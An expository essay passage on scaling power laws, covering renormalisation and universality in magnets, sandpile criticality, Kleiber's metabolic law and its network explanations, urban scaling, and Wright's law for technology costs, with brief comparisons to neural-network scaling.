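For Ising's chain a version of this calculation is short enough to do exactly. Let K = J/T be the strength of the interaction relative to the temperature. Instead of taking a majority, keep every second spin and add up the probabilities for both values of each spin in between. If the two neighbours of a removed spin match, the sum is 2·cosh 2K, and if they differ it is 2. The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain, with a new strength K′ given by

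e^(2K′) = cosh 2K

Starting from K = 1, repeated steps reduce K to 0.66, 0.35 and then 0.11. The interaction always fades towards zero, so over long distances the spins are independent. The chain therefore has no magnetisation at any temperature above absolute zero, as Ising found.

In two dimensions, if K starts below 0.441, it shrinks towards zero and the lattice is disordered, while if it starts above 0.441, it grows without limit and the lattice is magnetised. At exactly 0.441 the correlation length is infinite and remains so when each step divides it by three, so the system stays critical. Its interactions settle to values that further steps leave unchanged, called a fixed point. Kenneth Wilson added this idea around 1970 and turned Kadanoff's picture into a method of calculation called the renormalisation group.

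The exponents come from what happens close to the fixed point. If each block is b sites wide, one step multiplies the distance from the critical temperature, t, by a fixed factor b^(y_t). The correlation length in lattice spacings falls by a factor of b at the same time, so

ξ(t) = b·ξ(b^(y_t)·t)

Only a power law satisfies this for every b, and its exponent is −1/y_t. Hence ν = 1/y_t.

A weak magnetic field likewise grows by a factor b^(y_h) at each step, while the number of spins falls by b^d in d dimensions. Together these give m(t) = b^(y_h − d)·m(b^(y_t)·t) for the magnetisation per spin, and so

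β = (d − y_h)/y_t

In two dimensions, y_t = 1 and y_h = 15/8, so β is exactly 1/8. In three dimensions, simulations reviewed in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* give y_t = 1.588 and y_h = 2.482, so β = 0.326.

Wilson and Michael Fisher also found a way to calculate the exponents without simulations. Mean-field theory is correct above four dimensions, where fluctuations matter less, so they treated the number of dimensions, d, as a continuous variable and calculated how the exponents change just below four. The first correction gives β = 1/2 − (4 − d)/6, which is 1/3 in three dimensions. Later physicists added more terms and obtained 0.3257 ± 0.0025 without using any measurements of magnets or fluids.

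### Why the details drop out

A real material has many features that the Ising model leaves out, such as forces between more distant atoms or a different lattice. Each of these adds terms to the energy. Each renormalisation step multiplies a suitable combination of terms by b^y for some exponent y. If y is positive, the combination grows and is called relevant. The temperature difference t and the magnetic field are relevant, so an experimenter has to adjust both to reach the critical point.

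If y is negative, the combination shrinks and is called irrelevant. In the three-dimensional Ising model, the irrelevant combination that shrinks most slowly has a y of about −0.83. Grouping sites into blocks three wide reduces it to 40% of its previous size. After ten such steps, each block is 59,049 sites wide and about a ten-thousandth of the combination is left. Materials that start with different values of the irrelevant combinations therefore reach the same fixed point and have the same exponents.

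Grouping the sites of a three-dimensional lattice gives another three-dimensional lattice, so it preserves the dimension d, which appears directly in the formula for β. Grouping also preserves symmetry. In the Ising model, reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged and reverses every block, so the blocks have the same symmetry as the spins. Magnets whose spins can point in any direction within a plane have a different symmetry and different exponents, which they share with superfluid helium. Bulk iron, whose spins can point in any direction, has a third symmetry and a third set of exponents. The range of the forces also matters, since forces with a long enough range produce the mean-field exponents.

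Universality is the sharing of exponents by systems that differ in detail, and systems with the same exponents form a universality class. They share exponents because they converge under renormalisation, a process that Kadanoff's *Theories of Matter* stresses discards information. A physicist can therefore infer a material's class from its exponents, but very little about its atoms.

### What universality leaves out

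Materials in the same universality class can have different critical temperatures. Water and xenon share a class, but xenon's critical temperature is about 17 °C and water's is 374 °C. Yuan shows that the same is true of theoretical lattices, where three kinds of cubic lattice have identical exponents but different critical temperatures. Mean-field theory overestimates the critical temperature of the simplest of the three by about 33%.

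Universality does not cover most coefficients either. *Phenomenological Scale Factors for the Liquid-Vapor Critical Transition of Pure Fluids* lists a separate correlation-length coefficient for each of nineteen fluids. But some ratios of coefficients are universal, and these allow extra tests.

The power laws also hold only over a limited range. Far from T_c, the correlation length spans a few atoms, and the irrelevant terms still matter. Very close to T_c, the correlation length reaches the size of the sample, or of the undamaged regions within it, and the transition becomes rounded. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains that only an infinite system can have a sharp transition, because a finite system has a finite number of arrangements, so its properties always change smoothly.

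The limited range can bias a fitted exponent. Yuan simulated cubes between 4 and 20 spins wide and fitted a straight line to the peak magnetic response against size on logarithmic axes. The slope was 2.04, while the accepted value is 1.96. Yuan attributes the difference mainly to irrelevant terms that were still significant at these sizes, and the theory predicts how such terms shrink as size increases. Experimenters include similar corrections in their fits, but these add adjustable parameters. Ising and colleagues point out that a full fit to the heat capacity of a magnet can have eleven, so a good fit to one curve is weaker evidence than it looks.

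C. H. Back and colleagues carried out a more demanding test on a layer of iron one atom thick, deposited on tungsten. They measured β = 0.13 ± 0.02. From the magnetic response to a weak field, they obtained a second exponent, γ = 1.74 ± 0.05; the value in the two-dimensional Ising model is exactly 7/4. The response just above T_c was 40 ± 10 times stronger than at the same distance below, compared with a theoretical ratio of 37.7. The theory also requires 2β + γ to equal 2 in this case, and the measured exponents give 2.00.

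The reported agreement with theory spans 18 and 32 orders of magnitude. These ranges are less impressive than they sound because they are for combinations that include the magnetisation raised to about the 8th and 15th power. Changing the magnetisation by a factor of 100 changes its 15th power by 30 orders of magnitude. The stronger evidence is that several separately measured numbers match values fixed in advance, even though the iron layer has defects and its electrons move in ways the Ising model ignores.

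### Power laws without tuning: the sandpile

A magnet reaches its critical point only if someone sets its temperature to the right value. Earthquake sizes also follow a power law, with small earthquakes far more common than large ones, although no one tunes the conditions in the Earth's crust. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems move to a critical point by themselves, which they called self-organised criticality.

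Their example was a model of a sandpile on a square grid. In the model's usual form, each grain lands on a random site. A site with four or more grains topples, passing one grain to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge of the grid leave the pile. The next grain lands only when all toppling has stopped.

An empty grid can absorb new grains easily, so the pile builds up. Once the grid is nearly full, a single grain can start an avalanche that crosses the whole grid and carries sand over the edge. These two effects balance at an average of about 2.1 grains per site, whatever the starting arrangement. Avalanches then come in all sizes up to the size of the grid, with a heavy-tailed distribution. The model needs no carefully chosen temperature, but grains must arrive slowly enough for each avalanche to finish before the next starts.

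Experiments on real piles gave mixed results. Experimenters slowly turned a drum partly filled with grains, or dropped grains one at a time onto a conical pile, and usually recorded how much material fell over the rim. *On Self-Organized Criticality and Synchronization in Lattice Models of Coupled Dynamical Systems* reports that conical piles more than 30 to 40 grains across built up and collapsed in a repeating cycle, as the material in a drum had done. Such cycles have a characteristic size, which a critical system should not have. Some smaller piles did produce power laws. Manna's *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality* also reports good scaling for small piles and poor scaling for large ones. A critical power law should normally cover a wider range in a larger system, so this pattern counts against self-organized criticality in ordinary sand.

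Momentum is a likely reason. A rolling grain can keep moving down a slope on which a stationary grain would stay put, so sand starts to slide at one angle and stops at a shallower one. In the model, whether a site topples depends only on how many grains it holds. *Patterns and Collective Behavior in Granular Media* notes that, because of these two angles, one can argue that real sandpiles should not be strictly critical. But the same review cites an experiment with large, uniform glass beads that reported a power law with an exponent of about 1.5.

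The shape of the grains also seems to matter. Creutz's *Self-organized criticality* describes a study of rice piles in which long-grain rice behaved critically, while short-grain rice gave more ambiguous results. Long grains probably roll less easily, so momentum has less effect on them. The shape of a magnet's lattice doesn't change its critical exponents, but in these piles a change of grain was enough to put the power law in doubt.

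*Transition to Self-Organized Criticality in a Rice-Pile Model* points out that experiments often measure the energy or material leaving a pile, while theorists usually count the sites that topple, and one can follow a power law when the other doesn't. This weakens some of the negative results, but it doesn't explain why large piles collapse in cycles. The sandpile model shows that a system can reach a critical state without tuning, and some real piles may do so, but it doesn't show that earthquakes do. Fault models built on the same idea reproduce the statistics of real earthquakes, but researchers still disagree about whether even the best-known of these models is truly critical.

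### A standard for other power laws

For magnets and fluids, physicists can answer all three questions from the first section. Fluctuations on every scale produce the power law, dimension and symmetry determine the exponent, and the correlation length marks where the straight line stops. Measurements could also have contradicted the theory. For example, a one-atom layer with the symmetry of the Ising model and an exponent of 0.3 would have been a serious problem, although physicists could first have asked whether the material really had that symmetry.

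The sandpile model also had a mechanism, but experiments had to establish whether real piles shared it. Similarly, a trained network may not share the mechanism in a mathematical model of learning. Hestness and colleagues' finding that better network designs lowered the coefficient without changing the exponent resembles universality, as does the claim that language models form a universality class. To match the evidence for magnets, researchers would need to calculate the exponent from something measured separately and explain which changes to the data or the network should alter it.

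## Metabolism in animals and output in cities

In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist tried to do for animals what physicists had done for magnets, and calculate an exponent from the number of dimensions of space. They wanted to explain the 3/4 in Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolic rate B, the energy it uses per second, to its mass M:

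B = a·M^(3/4)

A 3-tonne elephant is 100,000 times heavier than a 30-gram mouse. By Kleiber's law, the elephant uses about 5,600 times as much energy (100,000^(3/4)), which is about one eighteenth as much per kilogram.

B here is the basal metabolic rate, that of an adult animal that is resting, has not eaten recently and is neither hot nor cold. These conditions can be hard to arrange. *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes an orca whose trainers spent several months teaching it to rest with a hood over its blowhole.

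Before Kleiber, most biologists expected an exponent of 2/3. Sarrus and Rameaux had argued in 1838 that a warm-blooded animal loses heat through its surface, and so must produce heat in proportion to its surface area. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its shape, its surface area grows fourfold and its mass eightfold, so surface area is proportional to M^(2/3). With this exponent, the elephant would use only about 2,150 times as much energy as the mouse.

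Max Kleiber, who studied farm animals in California, challenged the surface law in 1932 with 13 measurements, from a dove to a steer. The best-fitting exponent was 0.74, which he later rounded to 3/4, partly because that power was easy to work out on a slide rule. His line accounted for 99.9% of the variation on logarithmic axes, but this did not settle the exponent, because a line can fit almost perfectly on such axes and still have the wrong slope. Over a 100,000-fold range in mass, the two laws differ by a factor of only 2.6, while metabolic rate itself changes by a factor of thousands.

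### Deriving 3/4 from a branching network

West, Brown and Enquist's model starts from the blood vessels, which branch repeatedly from the aorta down to the capillaries. *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* (Savage, Deeds and Fontana, 2008) sets out the model's assumptions in full. In the model, every vessel splits into n smaller ones, until there are N capillaries.

1. Capillaries have the same size and the same flow in every species. Each delivers the same amount of oxygen, so B is proportional to N.
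2. The network fills the body. A vessel of length l supplies a region with a volume proportional to l³, and the regions at each level of branching add up to the whole body. Each level has n times as many vessels as the level above, so each vessel is n^(−1/3) times as long.
3. Natural selection has minimised the energy lost in pumping blood. Blood moves through large arteries in pulses, and part of each pulse bounces back at a junction unless the branches together have the same cross-section as the parent vessel. Each branch therefore has 1/n of its parent's cross-section.
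4. The volume of blood in a level is the number of vessels times their cross-section times their length. From one level to the next these change by factors of n, 1/n and n^(−1/3), so each level holds n^(−1/3) times as much blood as the level above.
5. It takes log N / log n rounds of branching to reach N capillaries. The aorta therefore holds N^(1/3) times as much blood as all the capillaries together, and the capillaries hold an amount proportional to N. The largest vessels dominate the total, which is proportional to N^(4/3).
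6. Blood volume is proportional to body mass. Hence M ∝ N^(4/3) ∝ B^(4/3), and B ∝ M^(3/4).

In d dimensions, the same derivation gives an exponent of d/(d + 1), so the 3 in 3/4 is the number of dimensions of the body. As with magnets, the exponent follows from something known independently, here the number of dimensions, so deriving it doesn't require measuring metabolic rates.

But the third step applies only to large vessels. In small ones friction causes most of the energy loss, and wider branches reduce it. Their total cross-section then grows at each junction, just enough for every level to hold the same volume of blood. A network made only of such vessels would have an exponent close to 1. A real animal has both kinds, so the full prediction is a sum of two terms:

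M = s₁·B^(4/3) + s₂·B

The exponent is exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal, where the first term dominates. Mammal masses span eight orders of magnitude, and Savage, Deeds and Fontana calculated that a straight line fitted to the model's predictions over that range would have a slope of 0.81. This was a problem for the theory, which Savage had earlier defended.

The derivation also had a mathematical problem. In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, Dodds, Rothman and Weitz checked the original calculation of minimum energy loss and found that its equations for pulsing blood gave the vessel walls a negative thickness. Reasonable repairs led to an exponent of 6/7. Step 3 above avoids this problem because it uses only the condition that pulses do not bounce back. So 3/4 follows from one particular kind of energy loss, not from minimal energy loss in general.

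Dodds and colleagues also questioned the first step. In a resting animal, not all capillaries deliver oxygen at the same time, so their number probably limits the maximum metabolic rate more than the basal one. Estimates of the exponent for the maximum rate are near 0.88, but biologists dispute these too.

### Two-thirds, three-quarters or a curve

Dodds and colleagues refitted three influential mammal datasets and split each at a body mass of 10 kg. The table gives the exponents, with the number of species or data points in brackets.

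| Collection | All masses | Below 10 kg | Above 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiber, 1932 | 0.738 (13) | 0.667 (5) | 0.754 (8) |
| Brody, 1945 | 0.718 (35) | 0.709 (26) | 0.760 (9) |
| Heusner, 1991 | 0.710 (391) | 0.668 (357) | 0.877 (34) |

In all three collections, the slope is steeper for large animals. Even Kleiber's small animals fit the surface law, though there are only five data points. For 398 species of birds, the exponent was 0.664, and the data clearly ruled out 3/4.

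White and Seymour (2003), in *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass(2/3)*, gathered data on 619 mammal species and argued that many of the large ones were still digesting food when measured, so their metabolic rates were not basal. Cattle and other large plant-eaters digest slowly. A cow may need a week without food before digestion stops raising its metabolic rate, but experimenters rarely fast an animal for more than three days. Such species are about 5% of mammals but made up almost a third of Kleiber's data. White and Seymour left them out, along with some smaller animals that posed similar problems, and got an exponent of 0.686. Adjusting the remaining data to a common body temperature lowered it to 0.675.

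The theory's defenders replied the next year in *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology* (Savage, Gillooly and colleagues, 2004), whose authors included West, Brown and Enquist. They corrected errors in earlier data collections and combined them into a set of 626 species. A line fitted to all the species had a slope of 0.712, significantly different from both 2/3 and 3/4. They noted that 477 of the species weighed less than a kilogram, so small mammals dominated the fit. When they averaged the species within 52 equal steps of logarithmic mass, the slope rose to 0.737, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.711 to 0.762. They also argued that basal rate was the wrong measure for settling the question, because heart and breathing rates fall roughly as M^(−1/4), as the theory predicts.

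Averaging by mass is a sensible correction if the true relation is a straight line, but if the relation is curved, averaging mainly gives more weight to the large animals, where the slope is steeper. Leaving out the large plant-eaters has the opposite effect. So both teams could have analysed their data competently and still disagreed.

The relation appears to be curved. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, found that the slope rises with mass in collections of 391 and 619 species. Kolokotrones and colleagues confirmed this in 2010 with a fit that included body temperature and the square of the logarithm of mass. *The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate* attributes much of the earlier dispute to the curve, since studies of smaller mammals tended to find slopes near 2/3 and studies of larger ones slopes near 3/4. It also suggests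 that sea mammals may cause some of the curvature. They are mostly large, and water carries heat away faster than air, which may allow them a higher metabolic rate.

The curvature is stronger evidence against the original network model than either exponent is. In the model, the slope falls from near 1 towards 3/4 as animals get larger, but the measured slope rises. Savage, Deeds and Fontana concluded that the model needed more biological detail, but that explaining metabolism through supply networks was still sound. The original model, for example, has large-vessel branching give way to small-vessel branching a fixed number of levels above the capillaries. According to *Exploration of Network Scaling* (2012), letting this transition shift in proportion to the size of the network gives a fit almost as good as Kolokotrones and colleagues' quadratic curve.

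This shows that a network model can be made compatible with the data, but it is weaker support than a correct prediction would be, because the model was changed after the curve was known. Other explanations can also fit the curve. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* adds a term proportional to mass to one proportional to M^(2/3), and the sum fits data on 637 mammals about as well as the quadratic does. Its slope rises from 2/3 towards 1 as mass increases, which matches the direction of the curve in the data, and the model needs no branching network.

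Even with more measurements and a wide range of masses, the fitted exponent depends on which organisms are included. *Metabolic rate, sleep duration, and body temperature* reports 0.735 for 817 species of mammals and 0.648 for 1,000 species of birds. Birds also have arteries and capillaries, so a theory based on vessels has to explain why their exponent is lower. Ilker and colleagues fitted separate lines to a larger survey and got about 0.8 for cold-blooded animals and 0.86 for single-celled organisms with a nucleus. When they put everything from bacteria to whales on one graph, spanning 22 orders of magnitude in mass, metabolic rate was roughly proportional to mass, which means an exponent near 1.

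### Other explanations of the same exponent

Even if the exponent were exactly 3/4, we could not infer the mechanism from it, because several unrelated arguments lead to the same value. In 1973 Thomas McMahon treated an animal's body as a column that must not buckle under its own weight. The length of a column of radius r can then grow only as r^(2/3). Its mass M grows as r^(8/3), so its cross-section grows as M^(3/4). McMahon assumed that muscle power is proportional to muscle cross-section and that metabolic rate is proportional to muscle power, so metabolic rate also grows as M^(3/4). But muscles account for little of a resting animal's energy use, and many organisms have no muscles.

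Banavar, Maritan and Rinaldo proposed a network theory in 1999 that needs no pulses. In their theory, a body L sites across has L³ sites that each use the same amount of energy. Blood travels a distance proportional to L to reach a typical site, so the volume of blood in transit grows as L³·L = L⁴. If blood volume is proportional to mass, B ∝ M^(3/4) again. Dodds and colleagues objected that sites of a fixed size would make body volume proportional to L³, which conflicts with a mass proportional to L⁴. Ilker and colleagues point out that the theory works only if the sites become sparser in larger animals.

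Biologists have traced the cause of the exponent in one small flatworm. *Schmidtea mediterranea* grows when it eats and shrinks when it starves, so Thommen and colleagues could vary its mass about a thousandfold without changing the species. They found an exponent very close to 3/4. Each cell used about the same amount of energy whatever the worm's size, but large worms stored more fuel, which added mass without adding much metabolism. Flatworms have no blood vessels, so pulses in arteries cannot explain the exponent in this species.

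Work on the network theory continues. Marchesi (2026), in *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem*, replaced the assumption about cross-sections with a general rule for a vessel of radius r₀ that splits in two:

r₀^q = r₁^q + r₂^q

In d dimensions the metabolic exponent is then dq/(2d + q). For d = 3, the exponent is 3/4 when q = 2, which preserves the cross-section, and 1 when q = 3, the best value for small vessels. West, Brown and Enquist had already relied on pulses for large arteries, although Marchesi presents the importance of pulses as a reversal of the usual account.

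The new element is an attempt to calculate q from separate measurements, such as how the thickness of a vessel's wall varies with its radius. This gives 2.89 for the coronary arteries of pigs, where the measured value is 2.70 ± 0.20, and 2.5 for the water canals of sponges, where the measured value is about 2. These comparisons test how vessels branch, and only indirectly test metabolism. For metabolism, Marchesi predicts a steeper slope in small mammals, of about 0.9, but the large collections of data show the opposite.

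Measured networks also branch less regularly than these models assume. *Branching principles of animal and plant networks* found that sister vessels differed in length in every network it examined, and that allowing for these differences raised the predicted metabolic exponent.

Clarke (2025) argues in *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology* that a complete theory must explain what constrains metabolism, predict the slope and account for the species that lie off the line. No theory has yet done all of this. Ilker and colleagues conclude that a single power law for all of life is too simple, though power laws remain useful approximations within particular groups.

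### The larger the city, the more output per person

West also worked with the physicist Luís Bettencourt and others on cities. In 2007 they used data from the United States, Germany and China to argue that many properties of a city are power laws in its population. *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* summarises their three groups of exponents:

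- Wages, patents and other products of social interaction grow faster than population, with exponents near 1.15.
- Things that each person needs, such as housing and household electricity, have exponents near 1.
- Roads, cables and other infrastructure grow more slowly than population, with exponents near 0.85.

With an exponent of 1.15, doubling a city's population multiplies its output by 2.22, so output per person rises by 11%. *Universities Scale Like Cities* gives the usual figure of 15%, which comes from mistaking the exponent for a percentage. With an exponent of 0.85, each doubling reduces infrastructure per person by about 10%.

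The proposed mechanism is that people in larger cities live closer together and so meet more often. *A model of urban scaling laws based on distance dependent interactions* describes Bettencourt and Lobo's version of this idea, in which closeness increases the number of possible encounters and makes dealings cheaper. A short calculation shows how the two exponents could be connected. Suppose people meet mainly on streets and other shared infrastructure, and the amount of infrastructure grows as N^0.85, where N is now the population. The number of people per unit of infrastructure then grows as N^0.15. If each person's output is proportional to this crowding, total output grows as N·N^0.15 = N^1.15. The calculation doesn't explain the 0.85, and it assumes that meetings turn into output at the same rate everywhere.

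The theory predicts different patterns of growth for exponents above and below 1. West, Brown and Enquist modelled an animal's growth as the difference between its metabolic rate, proportional to M^α, and the power needed to maintain its body, proportional to M. If α is below 1, maintenance eventually takes up the whole metabolic rate, and the animal stops growing at some adult size. If α is above 1, nothing in the equation stops growth once it has begun. Some papers, including *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, therefore put cities in a different class from animals, one capable of unlimited growth.

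### Where does a city end?

Researchers must choose where a city ends, whereas an animal's body has a clear boundary. If an official boundary leaves out a large city's suburbs, the city's output includes the work of commuters but its population excludes them, so output per resident looks too high. If large cities have more such commuters per resident than small ones, this alone can push the exponent above 1.

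In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013; journal version 2015), Arcaute and colleagues tested how much the scaling exponent depends on where city boundaries are drawn. They built up the cities of England and Wales from small statistical areas, varying the density an area needed to belong to a city's core and the share of commuters an outlying area needed to be attached to that core. For most indicators, the exponent stayed close to 1 wherever they drew the boundaries. They concluded that population alone is not enough to describe or predict the state of a city.

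For some quantities, the exponent moved from above 1 to below it as the city boundary changed. Barthelemy, in *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019), calls this a serious problem because theories of cities depend more on whether the exponent is above or below 1 than on its exact value. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) found similar reversals between two official definitions of a city, one based on continuous building and the other on where people work. The choice of boundary can also affect policy. The review *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) describes a case in which small cities appear greener than large ones under some boundaries but not others.

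Arcaute and colleagues found that most exponents for England and Wales stayed near 1 even when their city boundaries took commuting into account. The theory concerns people who live and work together, so a supporter could argue that only boundaries based on commuting test it fairly. Bettencourt and colleagues used such boundaries for the United States. England and Wales may be unusual because London is far larger than the other cities. In that case the finding might not apply to other countries, but the exception would still weaken the claim that the exponents are the same everywhere.

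The estimated exponent also depends on the statistical model. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms by least squares. Every city counts equally, so the many small towns have far more influence than the few large cities, much as small mammals dominated the fits for metabolism. The method also leaves out any town with no patents, because zero has no logarithm. Leitão and colleagues, in *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016), instead used explicit probability models of how a city's output varies around the power law, and tested whether the data required an exponent different from 1. They found that the estimate is sensitive to the choice of model.

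The disputed effect is small compared with the range of the data. Between a city of 100,000 people and one of 10 million, an exponent of 1.15 doubles output per person, while total output grows about 200-fold. On logarithmic axes the points would lie close to a straight line whether the exponent was 1 or 1.15, but the exponent matters for judging individual cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, argued that officials should compare a city with the power law instead of with the average per person, which mixes the effects of size with local success or failure. Suppose a city of 10 million produces 20% more per person than a city of one million. If the exponent is 1, the larger city is doing better than expected for its size, but if the exponent is 1.15, it should be producing 41% more per person and is doing worse than expected.

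## The falling cost of manufactured technologies

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that airframes became cheaper to build as manufacturers built more of them. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other products. Wright's law, the general form of the finding, is a power law:

cost = B·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and B and w are positive constants. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage. Companies and governments use these curves to forecast costs. Researchers have compared such forecasts with actual costs, but they have rarely tested forecasts made from the power laws for animals and cities.

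According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright originally measured the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far. Later studies mostly use the cost of current units, which falls with the same exponent once production is large. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright offered three explanations for the result and deliberately avoided calling it a learning curve, although many economists now do.

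A commonly reported figure is a 20% fall in unit cost per doubling of cumulative production. If the 100th unit costs $1,000, the 200th costs $800, the 400th $640 and the 800th $512. The exponent w satisfies 2^(−w) = 0.8, so w is about 0.32, and cumulative production must grow about 8.6-fold to halve the cost. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* calls the curve both the "Minus One-third Curve" and the "Eighty Per Cent Curve", because an exponent of −1/3 reduces cost to 2^(−1/3), or about 79%, of its previous level with each doubling.

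The value 0.32 is also close to the exponent of 0.34 for parameters in the Chinchilla formula and the exponent of 0.33 for the magnetisation of many magnets. Many measured exponents lie between 0 and 1, so some will nearly match by chance, and the similarity doesn't show that aeroplanes, language models and magnets share a mechanism.

Unlike magnets of the same class, technologies do not share one exponent. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fitted Wright's law to 51 products and technologies. The exponent w was 0.07 for wind turbines, 0.38 for solar panels and 0.85 for transistors, so costs fell by 5%, 23% and 44% with each doubling of cumulative production. They think the traditional figure of 20% almost surely reflects which products people happened to study first.

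### A model of trial and error

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives a power law from random attempts to improve a design. It builds on J. F. Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986), which treats a product as a single component.

Suppose a component's cost, c, lies between 0 and 1. Each attempt draws a new cost at random from that range, and the manufacturer keeps it only if it is lower than the current one. An attempt succeeds with probability c, and a success halves the cost on average, so the expected fall per attempt is c²/2. The cost therefore falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. Because halving the cost also halves the chance of success, each improvement takes about twice as long to find as the one before.

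In a real product, changing one part often forces changes in others. A factory that replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt may also have to change how it loads and packs. McNerney and colleagues' model therefore has n components, each of which affects d components, counting itself. An attempt at improvement has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that it affects.
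3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep all the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise keep all the old ones.

The exponent depends on how often step 4 succeeds. With two linked components, the pairs of new costs that add up to less than c form a triangle of area c²/2. With three, they form a pyramid of volume c³/6. In general the chance of success is proportional to c^d. A success again lowers the cost by an amount proportional to c, so

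dc/dt = −K·c^(d+1)

where K is a constant. The solution for large t is c ∝ t^(−1/d).

If the components are independent, d is 1 and doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If each component affects three, the exponent is −1/3 and doubling the attempts cuts the cost by about 21%. In that case, each halving of the cost makes the next success eight times less likely, because three random draws have to turn out well together.

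Cheap versions of a component may also be rarer than this calculation assumes. If the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, the exponent becomes −1/(γd). The total number of components, n, does not affect the exponent, though a larger n lengthens the slow start before the power law begins.

When some components affect more parts than others, the component that improves slowest eventually dominates the total cost and determines the exponent. In simulations with one such bottleneck, the cost stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. With several equally slow components, the cost fell more steadily because their separate drops averaged out.

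The model gives a possible cause for the power law and partly connects the exponent to something measurable. Engineers already chart which parts of a design affect which others, and d can be estimated from those charts. But γ is hard to measure separately. Setting γd = 3 gives roughly the familiar 20%, but the value is chosen to fit that figure, so the match doesn't test the model. McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing many technologies to see whether those with more tightly coupled designs improve more slowly.

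Engineers also don't search at random, and they can redesign a product so that fewer parts depend on one another. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. Nobody records the number of attempts, so researchers have to substitute something like cumulative production when they compare the model with data.

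The power law also continues indefinitely only if the cost of each component can keep falling toward zero. A minimum cost would eventually flatten the line, just as the entropy of text limits how far a model's loss can fall. In Muth's theory, cost reductions eventually stop because the search takes place within a fixed set of possibilities.

### Does production or time lower the cost?

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In research on technology costs, Moore's law has a more general meaning: the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time, however much of it people make. This seems to contradict Wright's law, but Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that the two can be identical:

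1. By Wright's law, cost = B·x^(−w).
2. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = A·e^(gt), where g is its growth rate.
3. Substituting gives cost = B·A^(−w)·e^(−wgt), which is an exponential fall at the rate m = wg.

Conversely, if cost falls exponentially and production grows exponentially for unrelated reasons, cost is still a power law in production, with w = m/g. Lafond and colleagues estimated w, m and g separately. The rates in the table are yearly changes in the natural logarithm.

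| Technology | Fall in cost, m | Growth of cumulative production, g | m/g | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Beer (Japan) | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 0.039 | 0.023 | 1.70 | 1.68 |

Isopropyl alcohol has a much larger exponent than solar panels, although its cost fell only a third as fast. Taken literally, the exponent means that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 69%. More likely, the exponent is large because production grew so slowly that even a modest fall in cost was large by comparison.

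Short-term swings in production could help separate the two laws, but adding up production over many years smooths out those swings. Lafond and colleagues calculated that when production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as that of yearly production. Falling costs can also raise production, because a cheaper product attracts more buyers. For AI models, it is similarly hard to separate the effect of training compute from that of time, because compute has also grown over time.

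Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) carried out a better test in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, using data on American arms production in the Second World War. Demand depended far more on military needs than on prices, and production rose and fell instead of growing exponentially. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. Across the three datasets, which include costs for more than 500 products, experience and a general time trend each explained about half of the average fall in cost.

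The effect of experience varied widely among products. An earlier study of a Boeing bomber plant found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed. Still, the wartime evidence suggests that making more of a product lowers its cost. It also suggests that a simple fit of Wright's law, which attributes the whole fall in cost to production, overstates how much a government can lower costs by ordering more units.

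### Forecasts scored against outcomes

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They fitted each formula to the costs up to a cutoff year and compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. They repeated this for other cutoff years.

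Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that it was excluded from the comparison. For the other five formulas, the results imply a typical error of about 10% one year ahead, a factor of 1.5 ten years ahead and a factor of 3 twenty years ahead.

Lafond and colleagues worked out how large the errors should be before making any forecasts. In their version of Wright's law, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by −w times the change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a random shock of typical size σ. If production grows steadily and the forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from (m is now a number of years), the expected squared error τ years ahead is

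σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the second from error in the estimated exponent, which makes the forecast less accurate every year. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of σ.

| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes | With 40 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
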